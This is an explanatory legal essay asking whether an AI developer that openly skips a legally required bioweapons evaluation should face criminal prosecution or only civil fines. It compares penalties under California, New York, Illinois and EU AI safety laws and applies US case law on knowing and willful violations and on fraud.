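# Criminal liability for knowingly breaking AI safety rules without deceiving anyone

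## What AI safety laws require and what a breach costs today

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to look for catastrophic risks, publish how they manage them, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All four laws use civil penalties, which are paid to the state without a criminal conviction. None makes it a crime to skip a safety test, though some pending bills would attach criminal penalties to AI safety rules.

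The example company is a hypothetical developer that earns $10 billion a year and has just trained a model large enough to fall under all four laws. In its published safety policy, the company promises to run a bioweapons evaluation before every release. Specialists give the model tasks involved in making a dangerous pathogen and measure how much its answers would help someone without training. The evaluation takes six weeks, and a competitor is about to launch. The company's lawyers advise that the law requires the evaluation. The chief executive releases the model without running it, and the company says so in the document it publishes that day. As far as anyone can tell, nobody is harmed. Should the state prosecute a company that knowingly broke the law but lied to no one, or only fine it?

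### What the laws require

A safety duty here means a legal obligation on an AI developer that is meant to reduce risk. A developer may have duties to evaluate its models, to follow its published safety policy, and to report. It matters which of these the example company has broken, because the American states impose hardly any standalone duty to evaluate.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", according to the statute's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework describes how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds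 it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards it then applies. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Beyond that, the developer decides what to test and when. SB 53 names no particular evaluation and sets no pass mark. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators in September 2025, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. But the law requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory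 staff, that the commitments in a framework legally bind the company that made them. In California, then, the bioweapons test is required because the example company promised to run it.

The company could also have withdrawn the promise. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company that removed the bioweapons evaluation on Monday and released its model on Tuesday would seem to comply with the law, provided it gave its reasons in time. The example company is in breach because it left the promise in place and ignored it. Both companies have exposed the public to the same risk, which complicates the case for treating the breach as a crime.

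New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It requires a framework covering the same ten matters, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which leaves a little less room for generalities.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework duty starts a year later, and from 2028 each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. No other state had required an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted material and must describe in a report any material deviation from the framework and disclosure requirements, along with the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report,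 the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor would probably find the example company's omission even if the company had kept quiet about it.

Of the four jurisdictions, only the European Union has a free-standing duty to evaluate. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. Kodama and Chen put the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The example company could not avoid the duty to evaluate by editing its own policy. Developers may sign a detailed Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories undertake to assess biological and other risks, and to give evaluators adequate access before release, with at least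 twenty business days recommended. They must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance another way.

Reporting duties are more alike across the four laws. In the three states, a large developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The example company makes its admission in this report. An honest account of a missing test probably satisfies the reporting duty, because the statutes require summaries of the assessments that a developer conducted, and a company that conducted none has nothing to summarise. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the example company has made none, so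 its only breach of state law is probably its failure to follow its own framework.

Developers must separately report critical safety incidents, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. The EU deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice and depend on the harm. For example, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm.

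| Law | Duty to evaluate | Duty to follow own framework | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only through the framework | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Only through the framework | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney General; a state office for missing filings |
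| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Only through the framework | Yes, from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Yes, directly | Through the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office |

### What a breach costs

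California's penalty clause covers four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false statement the law forbids, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. A court may impose up to $1 million for each violation, "dependent upon the severity of the violation", and only the state's Attorney General may bring the case. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so an Attorney General might try to find several in one release. The clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for failing to do so.

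New York penalises the same four failures, with a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, and rules out private lawsuits under the act. Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and an office in the Department of Financial Services can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. Illinois has the same main maximum penalties as New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them.

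New York's penalties were ten times higher before the state amended its RAISE Act. Under the original act, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each later one $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

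The European Union allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its other powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for evaluation and requiring corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus has postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, which concern uses of AI in sensitive settings. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. While the package was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much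 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which is based on the consolidated text of July 2026, still gives the 3% ceiling.

For the example company, $1 million is less than an hour's revenue. Three per cent of turnover is $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. Both amounts are maximums, and a first offender might pay far less.

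The American penalty clauses also make no reference to what the developer knew. The same maximum applies whether a junior employee overlooked a framework commitment or the chief executive chose to ignore it, and only the word "severity" lets a court treat the two differently. In the EU, the Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Carelessness is therefore enough, and the maximum does not rise for a deliberate breach.

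### The scale that California dropped

Earlier versions of SB 53 came close to making knowledge decisive in setting penalties. In early July 2025, the bill had a separate penalty for "willful or reckless" violations but left all the amounts blank. Committee amendments then replaced the blanks with a scale, which the committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), sets out in full. The maximum fine would have been $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and a first offender could have avoided it by correcting the violation within 30 days. The maximum would have been $100,000 if the violation was either knowing or created such a risk. If it was both, the maximum would have been $1 million for the first violation and $10 million for each later one.

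On that scale, the example company would have faced a maximum of $1 million if the release created a material risk, and $100,000 if it did not. The best evidence of whether it did would have been the evaluation the company skipped. This kind of scale is therefore flawed when the breach is a failure to test, because the developer's omission makes the more serious violation harder for the state to prove.

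By September the bill no longer contained the scale of penalties based on knowledge, and the enacted law does not contain it either. The committee's second analysis lists the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the loss of the audit requirement, among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but it does not list the removal of the knowledge tiers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told a hearing simply that the bill set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

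The change lowered the penalty for some breaches and raised it for others. A company that repeatedly and knowingly endangers people now risks a tenth of the penalty in the draft. A company that knowingly breaks a rule without endangering anyone risks up to $1 million, compared with $100,000 under the draft. A court may still treat a deliberate breach as more severe, but the statute does not require it to. The draft's penalties were also all civil. A legislature can punish a knowing breach more heavily than an innocent one without making it a crime, but people tend to overlook that option when they present the choice as one between prosecution and the present fines.

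### Promises that are not safety duties

AI companies also make promises that no statute backs. For example, several companies might sign a voluntary accord with the White House in which each promises to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

A signatory that hires no auditor by that date will have broken its promise, and the White House and the press may punish it for that, but it will not have breached a safety duty, because no law requires it to keep the promise. In 2028 the same omission by a large developer will breach the Illinois statute. A promise in a company's own framework starts as the company's choice, but SB 53 makes it binding. If a signatory copied its accord commitments into its framework, California could enforce them. If it told the public that it had hired an auditor when it had not, the ban on misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk might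 apply, but the wrong would then be the deception, not the failure to hire an auditor.

### How a crime differs from a civil wrong

Civil and criminal fines differ in how the state proves the breach and in what happens afterwards. Size does not distinguish them, since a civil fine of $300 million is larger than most criminal fines.

In an American civil case, the Attorney General ordinarily has to show that the breach more likely than not occurred. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, usually to a jury if the defendant insists on one. Those elements normally include a state of mind (mens rea). The European Commission investigates the provider and sets the fine itself without first going to court, and the provider can then challenge the decision before the EU's judges. The example company has admitted in writing that it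 did not run the test, so the higher criminal standard would make little difference to proving that central fact. It would matter much more in proving what a particular executive knew.

Unlike a civil penalty, a conviction is also a court's declaration, on behalf of the public, that the defendant did something wrong and deserves punishment. Companies often settle civil cases without admitting anything, and investors may come to see the payments as an ordinary business expense.

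Only a criminal court can impose prison as a punishment, and only on people. A convicted company faces a criminal record, court-supervised probation, and further consequences from other authorities. A licensing body may refuse or withdraw a licence. American agencies may exclude a convicted contractor from federal work, and for some offences the exclusion is automatic. For example, a company convicted under the Clean Water Act cannot perform federal contracts at the offending facility until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that it has corrected the problem. A company can also lose contracts over a civil judgment, though more often at an official's discretion. For an AI developer that sells to government departments, losing these contracts could do more harm than any fine in the three state laws.

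SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide that their duties add to obligations under other laws. A developer that defrauds its investors, or whose recklessness kills someone, can still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal statutes, whatever civil penalty the Attorney General seeks. The dispute is about companies that knowingly break a safety duty but deceive nobody and cause no known harm.

One view is that the state should prosecute only conduct that would be wrong even if no regulation forbade it, such as fraud or recklessly endangering people. On this view, a company that openly skips a required evaluation should pay a civil penalty, much larger than today's if necessary, but nobody should go to prison.

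The other answer is that if a developer knows the law requires a test for mass-casualty risk and skips it to beat a competitor, it has already wronged the people the test was meant to protect. On this view, the people who made the decision should face prosecution, because if the worst penalty is a fine, a rich company can pay it and break the rule anyway.

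## What counts as a knowing breach

Both views assume that the company broke the law knowingly, which can mean two things. A developer can know that it ran no bioweapons evaluation without knowing that the law required one, and American judges have long disagreed about which kind of knowledge a criminal statute requires. Here, a knowing breach means failing to perform a safety duty while aware of the facts that make it a failure. A willful breach is a knowing breach by someone who also knows that the conduct is unlawful. Since none of the four AI laws makes it a crime to skip a test, the best guide to how courts would read such an offence is a series of Supreme Court cases about crimes involving acid, food stamps, income tax, cash and handguns.

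### Knowing the facts

The leading case on factual knowledge is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971). Under federal law, anyone who "knowingly violates" a regulation on transporting dangerous goods could be imprisoned for up to a year. One regulation required shippers of certain acids to write "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. Prosecutors charged the company with shipping sulfuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without writing those words. The trial court dismissed the case because the charge did not describe a "knowing violation".

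The Supreme Court reinstated the charge. To be guilty, the company had to know what it was shipping, but not about the regulation. Someone who honestly thought the tank held distilled water would be innocent, but never having heard of the labelling rule would not excuse someone who knew it held acid. The majority reasoned that anyone who deals in dangerous products should expect regulation, and suggested that the answer might differ for pencils, dental floss or paper clips.

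Three justices dissented. Justice Stewart thought the ruling would hardly affect regular shippers, since any jury would infer that people in the business knew its rules. He thought it would mainly affect the casual shipper who sends one such package in a lifetime. The large developers that owe the main duties under SB 53 are not like casual shippers, so it matters less than one might expect whether a court would treat a language model as a dangerous product, like acid, or an ordinary one, like pencils.

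Sometimes "knowingly" covers more than the physical facts. Frank Liparota, who co-owned a Chicago sandwich shop, bought food stamps from an undercover agent at a discount, once paying $350 for $500 worth. It was a crime to "knowingly" acquire stamps in a manner that the statute or regulations did not authorise. Liparota knew he was buying food stamps, but in *Liparota v. United States* (1985), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew the purchase was unauthorised. Otherwise the law would make a criminal of someone who was sent stamps by mistake and tore them up. The majority also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

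The justices denied that they were excusing ignorance of the law. They compared the case to receiving stolen goods, where the buyer must know that the goods are stolen but need not know that buying them is a crime.

An AI offence could also easily leave unclear what a defendant must know. Suppose a statute punished anyone who "knowingly releases a model without a required evaluation". The word "knowingly" might apply only to the release, to the missing evaluation as well, or also to the fact that the law required one. If the legislature doesn't specify, the courts will have to decide.

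### Knowing the law

Legislatures often use "willfully" when they want prosecutors to prove some knowledge of the law. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing proper income tax returns after 1979. He had attended seminars run by people who thought the tax system was unconstitutional, and he testified that he sincerely believed he owed nothing. The trial judge told the jury that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defence, and the jury convicted him of willfully failing to file and willfully attempting to evade tax.

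In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside Cheek's tax convictions. Willfulness in tax law means the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". If Cheek sincerely believed that the tax code did not count wages as income, he did not know his duty, however unreasonable the belief. The majority made this exception to the rule that ignorance of the law is no defense because tax law is complex. It added that the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a jury is to find that the defendant held it.

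Cheek also argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional, but the majority held that this belief was no defence, because a person who has studied a law and decided that it is void knows what it says. He could have paid the tax and sued for a refund. By the same reasoning, a developer that thought California's law unconstitutional could challenge it in court, but could not ignore it and then plead good faith. Justice Scalia found the distinction between misunderstanding a law and believing it void incoherent. He asked how a statute that someone honestly believes to be void can be a "known legal duty", and he worried that people could be convicted for disobeying a regulation because they thought it contradicted the statute behind it.

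### Ratzlaf and the split payments

Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and he learned that banks had to do the same. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Federal law forbade customers to split up, or "structure", transactions to evade the banks' duty to report. Anyone "willfully violating" the ban faced up to five years in prison.

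Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the payments to avoid the reports, but said he had not known that this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that his ignorance made no difference, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The majority argued that the ban already required a purpose of evading reports, so the word "willfully" had to add a further requirement, that the defendant knew splitting the payments was illegal.

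Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that nobody splits up cash innocently. She wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or want to hide their savings from a former spouse. People also often avoid legal thresholds lawfully, for example by giving a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day. Since an ordinary person might not guess that splitting deposits was a crime, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew it was.

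Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought that Ratzlaf had enough warning because he knew that the law regulated large cash payments and he set out to evade it. Blackmun also pointed out that the duty to report fell on the bank. A customer could know about the bank's duty without realising that he had one of his own. But when the law places the duty on the defendant, knowing about the duty is nearly the same as knowing that one is breaking the law.

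The example company is in the same position as the bank. Its lawyers had told it that the law required the evaluation, so it knew that skipping it was illegal. A closer parallel to Ratzlaf would be a developer that stops a training run just short of 10^26 operations to stay outside the law. That is lawful unless a legislature forbids it, and if one did, a developer might well not realise that stopping short had become illegal.

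After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, a page from its manual for prosecutors. People already convicted filed petitions to overturn their convictions. Eight months after the ruling, Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring, effective 23 September 1994. Prosecutors now need to prove only that a person meant to evade the reports, so Justice Ginsburg's shopkeeper would be guilty of a felony. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, still allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

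Opponents of criminal penalties for AI companies can cite *Ratzlaf* as evidence that judges hesitate to punish conduct that isn't obviously wrong, but the majority was interpreting one word in one statute. It said Congress could have left out the requirement that defendants know their conduct is illegal, and Congress then removed it. The statute still requires a purpose of evading the reporting rules, so a person who splits deposits for convenience commits no crime.

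Four years later, in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a weaker reading of "willfully". Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised to file off the serial numbers and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners. He had no dealer's licence, and prosecutors had no evidence that he knew he needed one. The majority still upheld his conviction for willfully dealing without a licence, holding that he had to know his conduct was unlawful but not which law it broke. Justice Scalia objected that, under this reading, Bryan could be guilty because he knew his car was double-parked.

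The majority in *Bryan* distinguished *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* as cases about "highly technical statutes" that might trap people doing something apparently innocent. AI safety laws are technical too, and releasing software is normally lawful, so a court might well require a developer to know of the particular duty. Some courts have read "willfully" more loosely. According to a footnote in *Bryan*, some accepted careless disregard of the rules in disputes over gun dealers' licences. An appeals court accepted reckless disregard in the prosecution of the coal executive Don Blankenship.

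### Deliberate ignorance, recklessness and negligence

*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through "willful blindness", where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts that would make the conduct unlawful. Courts generally require evidence that the defendant thought such a fact was probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it, so a mere lack of curiosity is not enough.

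Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it without justification. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Either word can apply to the risk of breaking a rule or the risk of hurting people, and these risks are easy to confuse. The example company is certain it is breaking a rule, but it may or may not be reckless about hurting anyone.

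Recklessness about harm is much harder to prove. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew about the design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or threatening in about 30 earlier incidents, and she had ignored repeated warnings. The example company has no comparable record of warnings, partly because it skipped the test that might have produced one. An offence of knowing breach would not require prosecutors to prove that the company understood the danger, which is why it appeals to some people and troubles others.

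### Five versions of the example company

The facts of the example can be changed to give the company a different state of mind each time. The table assumes that a court treats the company as a single mind. How to count knowledge spread across many employees is a separate problem.

| What happened | State of mind | Guilty if the offence says "knowingly"? | Guilty if it says "willfully"? |
|---|---|---|---|
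| Staff forgot the evaluation and thought someone had run it | Negligence | No | No |
| The company ran a two-day automated quiz and believed that it was enough | Knows the facts, misreads the duty | Probably | No |
| Lawyers advised that the duty did not apply | Knows the facts, misreads the duty | Probably | Probably not |
| The chief executive suspected that the model had passed 10^26 operations and told engineers to stop counting | Deliberate ignorance | Yes | Only if he also knew of the duty |
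| The company decided to skip the evaluation and pay the fine | Willful breach | Yes | Yes |

The company that forgot is like the shipper who thinks the acid is water. It may deserve a civil penalty for carelessness, but it did not knowingly break a rule.

Whether the company is criminally liable for the two-day quiz depends on the wording of the offence. The company knows which test it ran. If a court later decides that the quiz fell short of the evaluation the framework promised, then under *International Minerals* the company has probably committed a knowing breach, even if it honestly thought it was complying. Under *Cheek* it has a defence. The majority quoted a 1933 tax case that protected people who misunderstood "the adequacy of the records" they kept, and a mistake about the adequacy of a test is very similar. If a legislature wants to avoid convicting companies over honest disagreements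 about test design, it should require willfulness for a conviction, and it can still fine those companies without it. Congress did something like this in 1986, when it let the government confiscate structured cash in civil proceedings without proving willfulness.

Relying on legal advice may also be a defence. In a footnote in *Ratzlaf*, the court accepted that good-faith reliance on a lawyer might show that the defendant lacked the necessary intent, but the defendant must really have believed the advice. Cheek produced a letter from a lawyer who supported him, but prosecutors produced evidence that another lawyer had told him the courts regarded his argument as frivolous. If a company consults one firm after another until it gets the answer it wants, a jury may conclude that it knew its conduct was illegal.

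Advice from the regulator carries more weight. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973), a company on trial for discharging pollutants into a river said it had relied on the responsible agency's regulations. The trial court refused to hear its evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was wrong to do so. Published guidance from an AI regulator on which tests are sufficient would protect companies that followed it and make it harder for others to claim they had misunderstood the rules.

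The chief executive who stops the count is avoiding a fact, whether the model is large enough for the law to apply, and a court would probably treat him as knowing that it is. If he had instead avoided asking lawyers what the law said, he would still be guilty under a statute that says "knowingly", because his ignorance of the law would not matter. Under a strict reading of "willfully", prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that he actually knew what the law said.

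The company that decides to break the rule and pay the fine commits a willful breach on any of these readings. It may sincerely believe that an early release will benefit the world, but under *Cheek* prosecutors do not have to prove any motive beyond the intention to violate a known duty.

Proving what the company knew could still be difficult, because prosecutors often rely on concealment as evidence of knowledge. In *Bryan*, the justices inferred from the defendant's use of stand-in buyers and his promise to remove serial numbers that he knew he was breaking the law. The example company hid nothing, and its lawyers could argue that it would hardly have announced what it did if it had thought it was committing a crime. Its published admission also does not prove that it knew the law required the test. The lawyers' memo would prove that, but such advice is normally confidential unless the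 company relies on it as a defence.

### Fair notice and vague duties

The law has to make clear in advance what it will punish. If a statute required developers to take "adequate" measures against catastrophic risk and made it a crime to knowingly breach that duty, it wouldn't be obvious what a company would have to know to be guilty.

The best precedent for such a law is *Boyce Motor Lines*, a 1952 case that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted at length in *International Minerals*. A regulation required drivers carrying explosives and inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A trucking company whose truck had gone through a tunnel argued that the rule was too vague to enforce. The justices upheld it, largely because the law punished only knowing violations. Prosecutors had to prove that a safer and commercially practicable route existed, and that the company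 either knew of it and chose the tunnel anyway or willfully neglected to look for one.

By analogy, an AI developer would knowingly breach a duty to take adequate measures if it knew of a practicable test that was clearly better than its own and chose not to run it. This standard is workable, though prosecutors would need expert evidence on whether the test was practicable and clearly better.

Justice Jackson dissented in *Boyce* because he did not think the word "knowing" fixed the rule's vagueness. He argued that a knowing violation requires knowledge of the facts, not the law, so a defendant can commit one without understanding the rule. *International Minerals* strengthened his objection by confirming that a defendant need not even know the rule exists. Requiring willfulness protects defendants better, because a company that honestly can't tell what "adequate" means doesn't know it is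 breaking the law.

A company that writes its own safety framework can hardly claim not to know the rules in it, but it can make those rules as vague as it likes. A company that promises "appropriate testing" will almost never knowingly break that promise, but one that promises a six-week bioweapons evaluation before every release could easily do so. If breaking a framework were a crime, lawyers would advise their clients to promise as little as possible, and the most careful developers would face the greatest risk of prosecution.

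The power to amend makes willfulness even harder to prove. California gives companies 30 days to publish a material change, so the example company might argue that its chief executive changed the framework by deciding to skip the evaluation, and that it hadn't published the change yet. A court might not believe this. But if the company sincerely thought that its decision counted as an amendment, it misunderstood its duty in good faith, and under *Cheek* that defeats willfulness.

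American law sometimes attaches criminal penalties to duties that apply to a single company. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to "knowingly" violate "any permit condition", as Carmichael notes in a law-journal article on the act. But a regulator issues a pollution permit, and the holder can't rewrite it at will. If a legislature wants to punish companies for breaking their frameworks, it could likewise require a regulator to approve each framework and any later change.

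Some safety duties, such as the annual audit in Illinois, avoid nearly all of these problems. If a large developer has not hired an auditor by the end of the year, it has breached the duty, and its managers can hardly be unaware of it. They might dispute whether a particular auditor was independent, but only if they hired one. An emergency order gives even clearer notice, because a government tells a named developer to stop or restrict a particular model.

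Supporters of criminal penalties can reply that criminal law often uses vague words. Juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care or whether someone used reasonable force in self-defence, and few people think those laws are unfair because they lack a precise formula. But most jurors have driven or ridden in a car and have some idea of what a sensible driver does. Hardly anyone outside a few companies and research groups has run a bioweapons evaluation, and the people who have may disagree about what makes a good one. Published standards could eventually reduce this problem. For now, the vagueness of "adequate" is a good reason not to prosecute the company that ran the two-day quiz. It is a much weaker reason not to prosecute a company that ran no test at all, because no sensible reading of "adequate" includes doing nothing.

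## Where a breach ends and deception begins

The example company ran no bioweapons evaluation and told everyone so. If it had claimed to have run one, prosecutors might not have needed a new AI law, because lying to officials or customers can already be a crime. Deception here means causing or trying to cause a false belief through a false statement, a half-truth or active concealment. Whether a deception is criminal depends largely on whom the company misleads and what it hopes to gain.

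### Why lying to a regulator is often not fraud

The main federal fraud statutes cover schemes that use the mail or electronic communications and allow up to 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant devised a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements or promises. The falsehood must also be "material", which roughly means that it could affect the decision of the person who hears it.

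A promise can count as a falsehood if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. If the example company already planned to skip the evaluation when it published its framework, the framework was deceptive from the start. But if the company only changed its mind later, when a competitor was about to launch, it broke a promise it had made honestly.

Most lies to regulators fall outside these statutes because a regulator usually has no money or property at stake. Carl Cleveland, a New Orleans lawyer, helped a family partnership apply for a state licence to run video poker machines at a truck stop. Prosecutors said that he and a client were the real owners, and that they hid this in the application because their tax and financial problems might have led the state to refuse the licence. A jury convicted him of mail fraud and related crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 121 months in prison.

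In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that lying to Louisiana in a licence application was not mail fraud. A licence may be valuable property once a business holds it, but until the state issues it, it is only part of the state's power to regulate. Louisiana had lost no money, since the partnership had paid its full share of revenue, more than $1.2 million. Such lies were still illegal, because Louisiana had a separate crime of making false statements in a licence application.

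Prosecutors later tried treating information as property. Louis Ciminelli, a builder, helped write the bidding rules for state-funded projects in Buffalo so that they favoured his own company, which won a $750 million project. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the non-profit running the bidding of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this theory. The justices reasoned that if information counted as property, "almost any deceptive act could be criminal".

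These two rulings would probably protect the example company from a fraud charge if it falsely told California's Attorney General that it had run the evaluation. The lie would deprive the state of information and a chance to enforce its law, but neither is property.

By contrast, someone who lies to a customer to win a contract can be guilty of fraud even without wanting the customer to lose money. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), where it upheld the fraud convictions. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. He had promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, as federal rules required, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The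 majority left *Cleveland* in place and said that tricking a government into issuing a gaming licence is still not wire fraud.

Suppose a hospital chain buys access only to models that have passed a bioweapons evaluation. If the example company falsely tells the chain that its model has passed and the chain signs a contract, the company has obtained money by lying. The company could not defend itself by showing that the model worked well and harmed nobody.

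The lie must still be material, and the justices did not settle how to test that. Under one approach, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it. Under a narrower approach, it must go to the essence of the bargain. Justice Thomas doubted that the rule about suppliers was material, because the contracts were for repairing bridges. A bioweapons evaluation is more relevant to a model than a supplier's ownership is to a bridge, but a customer who wants the model to write advertisements might not care about the evaluation. Justice Gorsuch worried that the majority's approach would make a babysitter a federal criminal if she lied about her criminal record and then took excellent care of the children.

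### False statements to government

A separate statute, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, covers lies to federal officials. Under the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*, it is a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The section also covers using a document one knows to be false and concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, from its archived manual for prosecutors, lists three questions: whether the statement or act was material, whether it concerned a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and whether the person acted knowingly and willfully.

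A company that knowingly tells a federal agency that it ran a test when it did not will usually meet all three requirements, none of which concerns money. A common test of materiality is whether the lie could have influenced the agency's decision, according to *Section 1001 False Statements*, a guide from the law firm Freeman Law.

To convict a company of lying to a federal agency about a test of its model, prosecutors do not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that any law required the test. A company could therefore commit a crime by lying about a voluntary test, while another could openly refuse to run a compulsory one without committing a crime.

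Section 1001 is of limited use for enforcing the state AI laws, because a lie told only to a state attorney general would not ordinarily be a federal matter. Prosecutors would have to rely on the state's general criminal law.

### From open defiance to concealment

The example company could handle its missing evaluation in several ways, some much more deceptive than others. The most honest is to announce on the day of release that the evaluation is missing. The company would then have deceived no one about the evaluation, but it could still deceive people about the danger. If it added that its scientists saw no cause for concern, when they had in fact begged the chief executive to wait, the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would probably apply.

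Suppose the company releases the model and says nothing. Under section 1001, silence counts as concealment only if prosecutors prove that the defendant had a duty to disclose the fact at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*. Some courts also require proof that the defendant actively hid it. A company that publishes no transparency report breaches the state laws a second time, but it is unclear whether the report must mention a test that the company skipped.

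The company's silence can still mislead people, because its framework promises a bioweapons evaluation before every release. Anyone who reads the framework and sees the new model will assume that the evaluation took place. A prosecutor could argue that the company left the promise on its website to create that belief. The company could reply that it forgot to update the page, and the prosecutor would find that hard to disprove without internal messages.

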